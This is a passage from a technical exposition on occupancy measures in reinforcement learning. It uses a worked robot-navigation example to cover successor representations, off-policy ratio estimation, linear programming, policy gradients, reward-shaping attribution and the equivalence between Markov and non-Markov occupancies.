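Replacing the reward with a count of visits gives the update for a whole row of M:

M(s, j) ← (1 − α) M(s, j) + α (1[s = j] + γ M(s′, j)), for every state j.

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, aimed to help agents generalise by giving states similar representations when similar states follow them, and illustrated the method with a navigation task. Yau and colleagues use a related update for their belief maps, which record expected visits alongside Q-values.

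Suppose the robot's table starts at zero, with α = 0.5, and the first run goes from the hall to the workshop to the dock, where the owner stops it. The hall's row becomes (0.5, 0, 0) and the workshop's becomes (0, 0.5, 0). On the next run, the step from the hall to the workshop changes the hall's row to (0.75, 0.225, 0), which now includes some visits to the workshop. The dock's entry in that row stays at zero until the robot has taken a step from the dock, then one from the workshop to the dock, and then one from the hall to the workshop.

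With enough visits to every state and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, the rows approach the true values, which are (1.68, 1.51, 6.81) for the hall. According to Rawat, sweeps with a known model generally converge geometrically, while updates from single transitions have only slower, sublinear guarantees that also require enough exploration.

*Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) shows how to learn the successor representation M with the temporal-difference rule, and how to compute it directly as M = (I − γP)⁻¹ when the transition matrix P is known or already learned. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats M and the occupancy measure ρ as equivalent up to the start distribution μ, since ρ(j) = Σₛ μ(s) M(s, j).

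Conventions also differ here. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) starts counting at the next state, as in K, so M = P(I − γP)⁻¹.

### Successor features

A successor table has one entry for every pair of states. With 10,000 states that is 100 million numbers, and a robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice. Successor features replace the states with a shorter list of properties. If φ(s) is a vector describing state s, then the successor features are the expected discounted sum of that vector along a run, and they satisfy

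ψ(s) = φ(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s, s′) ψ(s′).

Successor features are the same as the successor representation when there is one feature per state, but they lose some detail when there are fewer. If the robot's only features are "outside the dock" and "in the dock", the hall's successor features are (3.19, 6.81). These show how much of its discounted time the robot spends outside the dock, but not how much of that time is in the hall or the workshop. An explanation based on successor features can only mention places that the features distinguish. If a neural network has learned the features, they may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

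Using a network also weakens the guarantees. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the convergence of successor features under function approximation has been little analysed. The usual update moves the network's prediction towards a target that contains another of its own predictions, so the target shifts as the network learns. The paper instead minimises a fixed quantity, the mismatch between the two sides of the recursion, and proves that this converges under stated stability and regularity conditions. Convergence doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of visits, because at γ = 0.9 a mismatch of 0.1 everywhere can leave an error of 1.

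### Using data from another policy

Logs often come from another policy, such as that of an earlier version of the agent or a human operator, rather than the one the owner wants to explain. Rawat calls a method off-policy if it learns about a target policy from data that a different policy generated.

One way to use such a log is to weight each run by how much more likely it is under the target policy than under the policy that produced it. If the logged robot made 20 successive choices by tossing a fair coin, and the target policy always follows one fixed sequence, about one run in a million matches that sequence and gets a weight of about a million. Estimates based on a few weights this large are very unstable.

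Reweighting individual visits avoids these long products. Suppose the log comes from policy A, with steps weighted by 0.9ᵗ, and the target policy always goes straight on to the dock. The normalised occupancies of the hall, workshop and dock are (0.168, 0.151, 0.681) under policy A and (0.1, 0.09, 0.81) under the target policy. The ratio of target to logged occupancy is 0.595 for the hall and the workshop and 1.19 for the dock. Multiplying each logged visit's weight by the ratio for its state turns averages over the log into averages under the target policy.

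The same correction works when all steps in a log have equal weight. For the earlier log of 50-step runs under policy A, the ratios that recover A's own discounted occupancies are 4.2, 3.8 and 0.74 for the three places.

These ratios come from occupancies that the owner wouldn't normally have. To estimate them from data, one can use a version of the balance equation that involves only single transitions. van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, write it in terms of an arbitrary test function f. If w is the correct ratio for each pair of state and action, then

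E[ w(s, a) (f(s, a) − γ f(s′, a′)) ] = (1 − γ) E₀[ f(s, a) ].

The average on the left is over logged transitions from s to s′, with the next action a′ drawn from the target policy. The average on the right is over the first state and action of a run. Setting f to 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere gives the balance equation for that state.

Several methods choose w to minimize the largest violation of this identity over a large class of test functions. One of them, DualDICE (2019), doesn't require the probabilities with which the logging policy chose its actions. Van der Laan and Kallus point out that such methods depend on the class of test functions being rich enough to expose a wrong w.

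Their own method returns to repeated sweeps. Each sweep applies the balance update to the current ratio, then finds the closest function that the chosen type of model can represent. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They prove that the exact update shrinks this divergence by a factor of γ each time, much as the ordinary update shrinks the sum of absolute differences. With unlimited data, the fitted version also contracts if the model can represent the true ratio. Comparable methods for values usually need the model to represent every intermediate step exactly, but this method does not. With finite data, a statistical error remains that depends on how flexible the model is.

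*Average-DICE* (2025), another recent method, estimates the ratio by regression and reports stable and accurate results on both discrete and continuous tasks. In its survey of the field, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) notes that all these methods need the ratio to be finite. Using visits instead of whole runs stops the ratio from growing with the length of the run if the process settles quickly into its long-run behaviour, but it does not remove this requirement.

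### Models that generate future states

For a robot with a camera, examples of what the robot will see may be more useful than even a good ratio. A geometric horizon model generates these examples. Given a state and an action, it samples a future state, choosing how far ahead to look with probabilities proportional to the discount weights, so nearer times are more likely. A thousand samples starting from the hall would show where the robot goes. This avoids predicting one step at a time, where small errors build up over a long run.

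Farebrother and colleagues explain how to train such a model from single transitions. After a step to state s′, the training example is s′ with probability 1 − γ and a sample that the current model generates from s′ with probability γ. This procedure implements the successor recursion by sampling. The transitions can come from other policies because the model can use the target policy's action in s′.

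At γ = 0.9, nine-tenths of the model's training examples come from its own output, and at γ = 0.99, 99% do, so its mistakes can feed back into later training. Farebrother and colleagues write that earlier methods struggled to predict accurately beyond 20 to 50 steps. They use flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise gradually into realistic data. In their best version, the model learns from the intermediate stages of its own earlier predictions as well as from the finished samples. They report accurate models at more than five times the horizon of previous methods, and attribute most of the gain to less noise in the training signal.

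Later papers extend the approach. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) uses a variant of this training method for models that also take an intention as input. *Occupancy Modeling via Drifting* (2026) replaces the gradual transformation with a generator that produces a future state in one step.

*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) shows that one can drop the feedback loop and train the model directly on later states from the logged runs. The model then describes the mixture of policies that produced the log, and matches their occupancies only in the ideal case of infinitely long runs. This limits its use for explaining a particular agent. If half the logged robots headed for the dock and half wandered, the model would describe a mixture that may match no individual robot.

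### States the data do not cover

Suppose the owner's log comes from a robot that always went from the workshop back to the hall. The owner wants the occupancies for policy A, which goes from the workshop to the dock half the time. The log contains no data on what happens after that move, so no method can recover the dock's occupancy of 6.81 from the log alone. The result the owner gets instead depends on the method.

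Far from its data, a fitted transition model may predict values close to zero, as if the robot had vanished. Pratticò and colleagues found this in a system that learns to explore by spreading its occupancy as widely as possible. The training objective penalised concentrated visits, so a prediction of almost no visits incurred little penalty. In a deliberately severe test, where the model kept only its most recent batch of data, the policy switched back and forth between the first few rooms.

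Their remedy is to add a "sink" state that absorbs any occupancy the model can't account for. Without a sink, the robot's table would be (1.68, 1.51, 0), which adds up to 3.19 instead of 10. A sink would show the missing 6.81 to the owner. The full system covered its test environments with fewer samples than the alternatives, but the environments were small grid worlds with four actions, built to isolate this kind of failure.

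Neural networks can also overestimate occupancies, predicting frequent visits to states that the data never contained. In *SR-Reward*, Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025) trained successor features on expert demonstrations and used the size of the resulting vector as a reward, so that an agent would go where the expert often went. When they added noise to expert trajectories, a network with only the standard training gave the noisy versions scores similar to those of the originals. When they also trained the network on slightly perturbed examples, with lower targets for those further from the demonstrations, its scores fell sharply as the noise increased. They say that this works mainly near the demonstrations and doesn't prevent overestimates further away.

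If the target policy visits the dock but the log contains no visits to it, the density ratio there is infinite because its denominator is zero. To avoid this, Huang and Jiang cap the occupancy at a fixed multiple of the data distribution at every step and carry only the capped part forward to the next step. A higher cap keeps more of the policy's behaviour but makes the estimate noisier.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* gets the ratio from a pretrained successor model, using the identity that it equals (1 − γ) times the average successor density from the start, where "density" means visits relative to how common a state is in the data. The method sets the ratio to zero wherever there are no data and rescales the ratios to average about 1 over each batch. These steps suit its purpose of finding good policies that stay close to the data, but they could mislead someone who wants an explanation.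 Applied to the exact ratios for the robot's log, they would leave 69% of the discounted time in the hall, 31% in the workshop and none in the dock, with no sign that anything was missing.

van der Laan and Kallus avoid this by changing the question. When coverage fails, their method estimates the discounted visits that occur before the agent first reaches a pair of state and action that the data don't cover. For policy A, that includes all the visits to the hall, 1.68, and the half of the workshop visits that end in a return to the hall, 0.76. The total is 2.44 out of 10, so the log can account for less than a quarter of the policy's discounted time. They use this total as a measure of coverage. It is itself an estimate, because another learned model decides which pairs count as covered.

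## How occupancies determine expected return

Once the owner has the robot's occupancies, its expected return takes one line of arithmetic. Multiply each state's occupancy by its reward and add the results:

J(π) = Σₛ ρ(s) r(s).

For policy A this gives 1.68 × 0 + 1.51 × (−1) + 6.81 × 1 = 5.29, the figure that the value equations gave earlier. (The rounded occupancies add up to 5.30, and the exact ones to 5.294.)

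The proof only changes the order of two sums. At time t the robot's expected reward is the reward of each state times the probability of being there, so

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ Pr(sₜ = s) r(s) = Σₛ r(s) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s) = Σₛ ρ(s) r(s).

Reordering an infinite sum doesn't change its value if the absolute values of its terms have a finite total. Here that total is at most 10, because no reward is larger than 1 in absolute value and the weights add up to 10.

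*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* proves the same identity for any bounded function of state and action, so r doesn't have to be the reward. If the robot uses one unit of energy per step in the hall, three in the workshop and none in the dock, its expected discounted energy use is 1.68 + 4.54 = 6.22. The paper uses normalised occupancies, which give (1 − γ)J instead of J. For the robot, (1 − γ)J is 0.529, which is its average reward per step with earlier steps weighted more heavily.

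When the reward depends on the action, the identity uses state–action occupancies:

J(π) = Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s, a) r(s, a).

Suppose the workshop's penalty applied only to going back, with a reward of −2 for that move and 0 for going on to the dock. Policy A has a discounted occupancy of 0.756 for each move, so the penalty would still reduce its return by 1.51, leaving it at 5.29. A robot that always went straight on would avoid the penalty, and its return would rise from 7.2 to 8.1.

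The occupancies in the return identity can be reused with any reward. If the dock's reward fell to 0.5, the owner could use the old table to get 3.40 − 1.51 = 1.89. A new start distribution requires new occupancies, however. In that case the earlier formula, J = Σ μ(s)V(s), still works with the same values, which need recomputing when the rewards change.

### Finding the best policy with a linear program

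The expected return is linear in the occupancies, and so are the balance equations that tie the occupancies together. One can therefore look for the best occupancies first and work out the policy afterwards. The unknowns are numbers x(s, a), one for each pair of state and action. The program is to maximise

Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to x(s, a) ≥ 0 and, for every state s′,

Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ p(s′ | s, a) x(s, a).

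No policy appears in these constraints. The transition probabilities in them belong to the environment, so the program covers every policy at once.

The robot's program has four unknowns: its visits to the hall, its visits to the dock, and its two moves from the workshop. Write b for the discounted number of times it goes back from the workshop to the hall. The three balance equations then fix everything else:

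ρ(H) = 1 + 0.9b

ρ(W) = 0.9 + 0.81b

ρ(D) = 8.1 − 1.71b

The return is ρ(D) − ρ(W) = 7.2 − 2.52b. It is highest at b = 0, when the agent always goes on to the dock. The value of b can't exceed 4.74, because the number of moves to the dock would then be negative.

| Policy in the workshop | b | ρ(H) | ρ(W) | ρ(D) | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always on to the dock | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
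| Policy A | 0.756 | 1.68 | 1.51 | 6.81 | 5.29 |
| Always back to the hall | 4.74 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 | −4.74 |

As before, dividing each action's count by the total for its state gives the policy:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′).

The policy recovered from any feasible x has x as its occupancy. This is because the state totals of x satisfy the balance equation for that policy, which has only one solution by the contraction argument. Any set of visits the program returns is therefore one that a robot could achieve.

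A second linear program solves the same problem with values as the unknowns. Van Roy (2025), in *Linear Programming*, minimises the sum of V(s) over all states, subject to

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for every state and action. For the robot the solution is V = (7.2, 8, 10), and the hall's 7.2 is the maximum the occupancy program found. The two programs are duals, meaning that each constraint in one corresponds to an unknown in the other. (To match exactly, the value program has to weight the states by μ. Van Roy's plain sum corresponds to one start in every state.) With n states and m actions in each, the value program has n unknowns and nm constraints, and the occupancy program has the reverse, apart from the requirement that no count be negative. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* call the occupancy version generally more efficient to solve.

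### Why the corners are deterministic policies

The feasible occupancies form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, like a polygon or a cube but in any number of dimensions. The sides are flat because every constraint is linear. The region is bounded because the counts always add up to 1/(1 − γ). The robot's polytope is a line segment, and the first and last rows of the table are its ends. (The same shape is useful for predicting what an agent will do when its reward is slightly wrong.)

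A corner is a feasible point that doesn't lie strictly between two other feasible points. If a policy randomises in a state it visits, its occupancies can't be a corner. Shifting a little probability from one of its actions to another in that state moves the occupancies along a straight line, and shifting probability the other way moves them in the opposite direction along the same line. The original point therefore lies between two other feasible points. Policy A, for example, lies between the two ends of the robot's segment.

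Conversely, every deterministic policy gives a corner. Suppose its occupancies lay between two other feasible points. Occupancies can't be negative, so both points must be zero wherever the policy's occupancies are zero. Both would then describe taking the policy's action in every visited state, so both would satisfy that policy's balance equation. That equation has only one solution, so both points would equal the policy's occupancies, which contradicts the assumption that they were different. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove that corners come from deterministic policies in a more general setting, where the states may form a continuum and some policies have infinite occupancies.

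A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so at least one deterministic policy is optimal for a given start, though other policies may tie with it.

Extra constraints can change this, because they cut the polytope and create new corners. Suppose the robot has to be in the workshop for inspections, so the owner wants ρ(W) to be at least 1.2. The best feasible point is now b = 0.37, which lies between the two ends and has a return of 6.27. Piunovskiy and Zhang show that, under mild conditions, a problem with k constraints has a solution that mixes at most k + 1 deterministic policies. There is one constraint here, so two policies are enough. At the start of each run, the owner could choose "always on" with probability 92% and "always back" with probability 8%.

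An owner might not like a robot that never reaches the dock in 8% of its runs. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) gives a technique for converting any such mixture of policies into a single stationary policy, which uses the same action probabilities every time it visits a given state. The technique divides the mixture's occupancy for each state and action by its total occupancy for that state. For the robot, this gives a policy that goes on to the dock with probability 0.69 on each visit. This policy has the same occupancies as the mixture, although its individual runs are quite different.

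### States the policy never visits

Dividing the counts can't recover a policy for states the agent never visits. If every run began in the dock, "always on" and "always back" would share the corner (0, 0, 10). If somebody then carried the robot to the workshop, the program's solution would not specify an action, and the robot would follow whatever default the programmer had chosen for dividing by zero.

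Giving every state some positive start probability removes the problem, since every state has a positive occupancy under every policy. It also makes the match between corners and deterministic policies exact. If the policy can choose freely in each state, the solution is still optimal for the original start distribution, because one policy is best from every start. Mambelli, Bongers and colleagues (2024), in *When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?*, point out that this no longer holds when the policy comes from a restricted class, such as the functions a particular neural network can represent. Improving the action in one state may then make it worse in another, and the best compromise depends on how much weight each state gets.

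### The weights in a policy gradient

Many learning algorithms describe the policy by parameters θ and, instead of solving a program of this kind, repeatedly change θ a little in the direction that increases the return. That direction is the gradient of J, which also depends on occupancies.

Start from V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a) and differentiate both factors. The change in Q comes only from the change in later values, so

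∇V(s) = g(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s, s′) ∇V(s′), where g(s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a).

This is the ordinary equation for a value function, with g as the reward. The return identity then gives the gradient of the return at once:

∇J = Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a).

This is the policy gradient theorem. Changing the policy in one state also changes how often the agent visits the others, but the formula has no separate term for this effect because Q already includes later rewards. If the robot's only parameter is its probability of going on to the dock, the gradient is 1.51 × (8 − 3.76) = 6.41. Raising the probability from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about 0.064 to the return.

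An estimate of the gradient from experience should weight states in proportion to their discounted occupancy. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) describes two ways to do this, both of which can also be used to estimate occupancies from runs. The first keeps only the last state of a run that is ended at random. The second keeps every state and multiplies its term in the gradient estimate by γᵗ, which wastes less data.

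In practice, most programs do neither. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains that popular algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) store the steps of recent runs and sample from them uniformly. These algorithms discount the rewards within Q but not the states. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) also reports that practitioners usually leave out the factor γᵗ. According to *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (2019), a likely reason is that the factor gives late steps almost no weight, which would waste most of the data from a long run.

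The omission is harmless for the robot. The workshop makes up 4% of a 50-step log instead of 15%, so the update is smaller, but it points the same way because the workshop is the only place where the robot has a choice. Problems arise when one parameter controls the policy in several states. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) gives an example in which the agent makes two choices that matter and takes the first action with the same probability p in both. In the first state, that action earns 2 more than the alternative. In the second state, it earns 4 less immediately but leads to a reward 200 higher on the following step.

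With γ = 0, only the first reward counts, and the correct gradient, 2p(1 − p), raises p. The update without the state weights adds the second state's immediate loss at full weight. The total is 2p(1 − p) − 4p(1 − p), which is negative, so p falls towards zero. This is the worst possible policy for both the discounted return and the undiscounted return, which tends to −99 when it could have been 99. The update fails because it gives full weight to the second state, whose reward doesn't affect the discounted return, while leaving out the 200 on the next step from the value of the action there.

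Nota and Thomas's other result holds for every γ below 1, not just the extreme case of zero. They show that the update is not, in general, the gradient of any objective, so the algorithm need not be maximising anything definite. For any smooth function of two parameters, differentiating by one and then the other gives the same answer in either order. In an example with two states and a separate parameter for each, the two orders differ by an amount proportional to 1 − γ, so no such objective exists. The update can still be a true gradient in particular problems, for instance when every run lasts one step. Nota and Thomas also reviewed the papers behind eight popular algorithms and found that only one acknowledged leaving out the factor. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) instead treats the update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted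 return.

Wang and colleagues explain why the practice often works anyway. If the policy has separate parameters for each state and every state can be a starting state, the update still converges to the best return, provided the process meets one of two conditions: every run ends under every policy, or the agent keeps moving among all the states under every policy. The robot's building meets neither condition, since the robot can go back and forth between the hall and workshop forever. Under the same assumptions that guarantee convergence, the gap between the discounted and undiscounted state distributions shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ.

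The biased update can even be faster than the corrected one. Wang and colleagues derive a test for when this happens, for policies with a separate softmax parameter for each state and action, assuming a single best action in every state. They divide each state's share of discounted time under the best policy by its undiscounted share, then average these ratios over the states. The biased update eventually approaches the best return faster if the average is below 1 and more slowly if it is above 1. In their experiments with neural networks on two small grid worlds and a swinging-arm task, the biased update sometimes learned faster at low discount factors, though the corrected update improved faster at first in some settings.

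An agent trained with uniform sampling learns from late states as much as from early ones. An explanation based on its discounted occupancies correctly describes where the agent goes, but those occupancies may not be the weights that shaped its policy.

### Does a state contribute ρ(s)r(s) to the return?

The return identity splits J into one term for each state: 6.81 for the dock, −1.51 for the workshop and 0 for the hall. These terms alone don't show that the robot does well because of the dock and in spite of the workshop, though an owner who reads each term as that state's contribution might conclude this.

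A standard method of changing rewards shows what is wrong with this reading. Reward shaping adds extra rewards that make a task easier to learn. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, mention it as one of the most practical remedies when rewards are sparse, citing work from 1999. In the potential-based form, the designer picks a number Φ(s), the potential, for each state, and replaces the reward for a move from s to s′ by

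r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the dock has potential 10 and the hall and workshop have potential 0, going from the workshop to the dock earns −1 + 9 = 8, and going back to the hall still earns −1. Policy A makes each move half the time, so its average reward in the workshop is 3.5. A step in the dock earns 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and a step in the hall still earns 0. The return is therefore the workshop's discounted occupancy times its average reward, or 1.51 × 3.5 = 5.29.

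So the return is unchanged, and the workshop now supplies all of it. This follows from the balance equation. The total effect of the potential on the return is

Σₛ ρ(s) [γ Σₛ′ P(s, s′) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] = Σₛ′ Φ(s′) [γ Σₛ ρ(s) P(s, s′) − ρ(s′)] = −Σₛ′ μ(s′) Φ(s′).

The last step holds because the visits to each state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. The result doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect how the policies rank. Here the amount is zero because every run starts in the hall, which has potential 0.

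One can move the credit anywhere. If the workshop also has a potential, of 3.5, the hall supplies the entire return.

| Potentials (H, W, D) | Average rewards under policy A | Contributions | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, −1, 1 | 0, −1.51, 6.81 | 5.29 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 0, 3.5, 0 | 0, 5.29, 0 | 5.29 |
| 0, 3.5, 10 | 3.15, 0, 0 | 5.29, 0, 0 | 5.29 |

For a given policy, we can divide the 5.29 among the three places in any way by choosing suitable potentials. The choice doesn't change how the robot behaves or which policies its owner has reason to prefer, so the resulting differences in contributions can't be facts about the robot alone.

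A state's contribution to expected return is always relative to a stated reward function, so it can change when the rewards are shaped. Suppose the dock pays the owner one pound for every step the robot spends there, and the workshop charges one pound per step. The discounted income from the dock is then £6.81, and the discounted bill from the workshop is £1.51. The shaped rewards do not correspond to these actual payments.

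I think the reply succeeds for rewards that measure something outside the training program, such as money, energy or damage.

It is weaker for the rewards that most agents learn from. Designers often choose these rewards, including shaping terms, because they make training work, and any row of the table could have produced the same policy. An explanation that credits the dock therefore describes how the designer specified the task.

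Even when rewards are real money, a state's contribution records only where payments occur, not how the return would change without that state. The workshop contributes −1.51, but closing it to save that amount would leave the robot stuck in the hall and reduce the return from 5.29 to 0.

The objection also applies to methods that divide an agent's return over time. Lee splits an agent's value into the reward it earns before and after visiting a chosen state, and calls the result "a causal account" of the outcome. If the owner splits policy A's return at the robot's first arrival in the dock, the parts are −1.51 before and 6.81 after under the original rewards, but 5.29 before and 0 after under the first set of shaped rewards. Comparing what two policies would earn from the same state onwards is safer, because shaping lowers both values by Φ(s) and so leaves their difference unchanged.

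A similar comparison gives a better answer to the owner who wants to know where policy A loses reward. Wang and colleagues make use of the performance difference lemma, which they credit to Kakade and Langford (2002). With the best policy as the reference, and V* and Q* as its value functions, the lemma gives

J(π) = J* − Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s, a) [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)].

Each bracket is the return lost by taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. For going back from the workshop, the loss is 8 − 5.48 = 2.52, which is also the coefficient of b in the linear program. Every other move loses nothing. Policy A's occupancy for going back is 0.756, so its whole shortfall of 1.91 comes from that move, and no potential can shift the shortfall to another move. The owner needs a reference policy to use this method. When policies differ in several states, the shortfall attributed to each move also depends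 on which policy's occupancies are used as weights, because the lemma holds with the two policies in either role.

### Objectives that are not linear in occupancy

So far the goal has been a sum of rewards, which is linear in the occupancies. Some goals depend on the occupancies in other ways. Hazan and colleagues study an agent with no reward at all, whose task is to explore by spreading its visits as evenly as possible. They measure evenness by the entropy of the normalised occupancy,

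H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) log d(s),

which is largest when every state has an equal share.

The robot's entropy is 0.62 if it goes straight to the dock, 0.69 if it always goes back, and 0.85 under policy A. The maximum is about 1.098, just below the limit of log 3, and the robot reaches it by going on to the dock with probability 0.117 on each visit to the workshop. Its shares of discounted time are then 0.351, 0.316 and 0.334. This point lies inside the segment, so no deterministic policy achieves it.

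No fixed reward can make an interior point of the segment the robot's only optimal choice. Expected return is linear in occupancy, so if it is highest at an interior point, it is equally high at both ends.

Entropy is concave in the occupancies, so the average of two occupancy tables has at least the average of their entropies. With a known model, maximising entropy is therefore a convex optimisation problem over the same polytope. However, entropy is not concave in the policy. Hazan and colleagues give an example with six states where two policies each end up in three final states with equal probability. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that ends up in those states with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which is less even than either.

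Their algorithm turns the problem into a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. It estimates the occupancies of the current mixture of policies and gives each state a reward equal to the slope of the objective with respect to that state's occupancy, which for entropy is −log d(s) − 1. It then finds a good policy for that reward, adds it to the mixture with a small weight, and repeats. Starting from policy A, the rewards would be 0.78 in the hall, 0.89 in the workshop and −0.62 in the dock, so the next policy would avoid the dock. The rewards change as the visits even out. At the maximum, every policy has the same expected return under the current reward, so no new policy can improve the mixture. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of states.

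*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to any smooth function of the occupancies. Its examples include imitating an expert by matching the expert's occupancies, and training several policies that visit different places. Methods that improve a policy in small steps still work, because the objective is almost linear near the current policy. Q-learning needs changes because it assumes a fixed reward function, whereas here the rewards depend on the policy. For example, the dock's reward is −0.62 when the robot follows policy A and about 0.10 when it follows the most even policy, even though the building is unchanged. A table of ρ(s)r(s) for such an agent would therefore describe only the latest round of training.

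## What visit frequencies leave undetermined

Two agents with the same state–action occupancies have the same expected return under any reward function. When the agent can observe the full state, Markov policies and occupancies correspond one to one, except for what a policy does in states the agent never visits. This fails for agents with memory, which can have the same occupancies and still act differently. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) relies on the correspondence for Markov policies when it says that occupancies "fully characterize" a policy, and it uses distances between occupancies to build collections of controllers that act in different ways.

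### One coin toss or many

An agent faces a machine with a single state and two levers, left and right, and pulls one lever on every step, forever. A one-toss agent tosses a fair coin before its first pull to choose a lever, then pulls that lever every time. A many-toss agent tosses the coin before each pull.

At any given step, each agent pulls the left lever with probability 1/2, so with γ = 0.9 both have an occupancy of 5 for each lever. Their occupancies would match under any other discount factor too, because their probabilities match at every step. But the one-toss agent never changes levers during a run, while the many-toss agent has only a 1 in 512 chance of starting a run with ten pulls of the same lever. The description "it uses both levers about equally" is true of almost every long run of the many-toss agent but of no run of the one-toss agent.

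The difference matters even for ordinary rewards. If the left lever pays 1 and the right lever pays nothing, both agents have an expected return of 5. The one-toss agent gets either 0 or 10, while the many-toss agent's returns cluster around 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.15. A machine owner who could afford to lose 5 but not 10 would care which agent was playing.

### The occupancy equivalence theorem

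The two levers are an instance of a general result. Laroche and colleagues prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that for any policy, however much it remembers, some Markov policy has the same state–action occupancies. The Markov policy is the one that comes from dividing the counts:

π′(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / ρ(s).

For the one-toss agent, π′ is the many-toss agent.

With finitely many states and γ below 1, an agent's occupancies satisfy the linear program's constraints even if the agent has memory, because the environment's transitions still depend only on the current state and action. By the earlier argument, dividing each state-action occupancy by the total occupancy of its state then gives a Markov policy with the same occupancies.

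The theorem's only condition is that the occupancy measure must be σ-finite, meaning that the states can be divided into countably many sets, each with finite occupancy. This always holds when γ is below 1, because the total occupancy is then at most 1/(1 − γ).

Laroche and colleagues show that, without discounting, a Markov agent cannot always match the expected action counts of a non-Markov agent. Suppose that pulling the right lever ends the run. An agent tosses a fair coin to choose its first lever, and if it chooses left, it pulls left forever. Its expected number of right pulls is 1/2, and its expected number of left pulls is infinite. A Markov agent with any chance of pulling right will eventually do so and end the run, so its expected number of right pulls is 1. Otherwise the expected number is 0. No Markov agent can therefore match the first agent's expected 1/2 right pulls.

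With γ = 0.9, the theorem applies again. The original agent's occupancies are 5 for left and 0.5 for right, and a Markov agent that pulls right with probability 1/11 on each step has the same occupancies. But the Markov agent is certain to end its run eventually, while the original agent has a 50% chance of never ending it, so the owner can't determine from the occupancies whether the machine will ever stop.

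### What the theorem is good for

Because expected return depends only on occupancies, the theorem implies that an agent can't raise it by remembering more than the current state. Many proofs about learning from logged data assume that a single Markov policy produced the log, which is often false. Laroche and colleagues give the example of medical records, where different doctors treat the same patient. Their theorem extends these proofs to such data, because some Markov policy would have produced the same occupancies.

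Occupancies are less helpful for explaining what an agent does than for calculating its average return. For example, a robot that always goes back to the hall after its first visit to the workshop and on to the dock after its second follows the same route in every run, which is hall, workshop, hall, workshop, dock. Its occupancies are 1.81 for the hall, 1.63 for the workshop and 6.56 for the dock, and its return is always 4.93. The Markov policy with the same occupancies goes on to the dock with probability 0.45 on each visit to the workshop. Its average return is also 4.93, but only about a quarter of its runs follow the original robot's route. In 45% of its runs, it goes to the dock after its first visit to the workshop, which the original robot never does.

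Laroche and colleagues prove that any finite sequence of states and actions that the original policy can produce also has a positive probability under the Markov policy. An owner who explains the robot with the Markov policy may therefore expect behaviour that never occurs, but will never rule out anything the robot does.

This can also affect what another system learns from the robot's runs. Laroche and colleagues note that Decision Transformers, which learn which actions go with high returns, depend on whole runs and not just on occupancies. The Markov robot's log includes runs with a return of 7.2 that such a system could imitate, while every run in the original robot's log has a return of 4.93.

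The Markov policy also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.5, it goes on to the dock with probability 0.2 instead of 0.45. The robot leaves the workshop once in each direction per run, so if the owner counts moves in a log without discounting, the probability is 1/2. This gives policy A, whose runs vary much more than this robot's. A truly Markov policy would give the same probabilities at every γ, so a change with γ is a sign of memory. But an agent with memory can also give the same probabilities at every γ, as the one-toss agent shows.

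If the owner knows what the agent remembers, adding it to the state works here too. When the lever machine's state includes the last lever pulled, the occupancy for switching levers is zero for the one-toss agent and positive for the many-toss agent.

When the owner doesn't know, whole runs are the obvious evidence. Ten pulls are nearly enough to tell the two lever agents apart. Searching for an unknown kind of memory is harder. If an agent might respond to any pattern in its last ten pulls, the owner needs data on all 1,024 patterns.

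The theorem covers memory only within a run, so it doesn't apply to agents that are still learning, which carry memory from one run to the next. Laroche and colleagues point out that one can still find a Markov policy that matches the combined log of all the runs, but that this log doesn't give the learning agent's own occupancies, which change as it learns.

### Average runs and single runs

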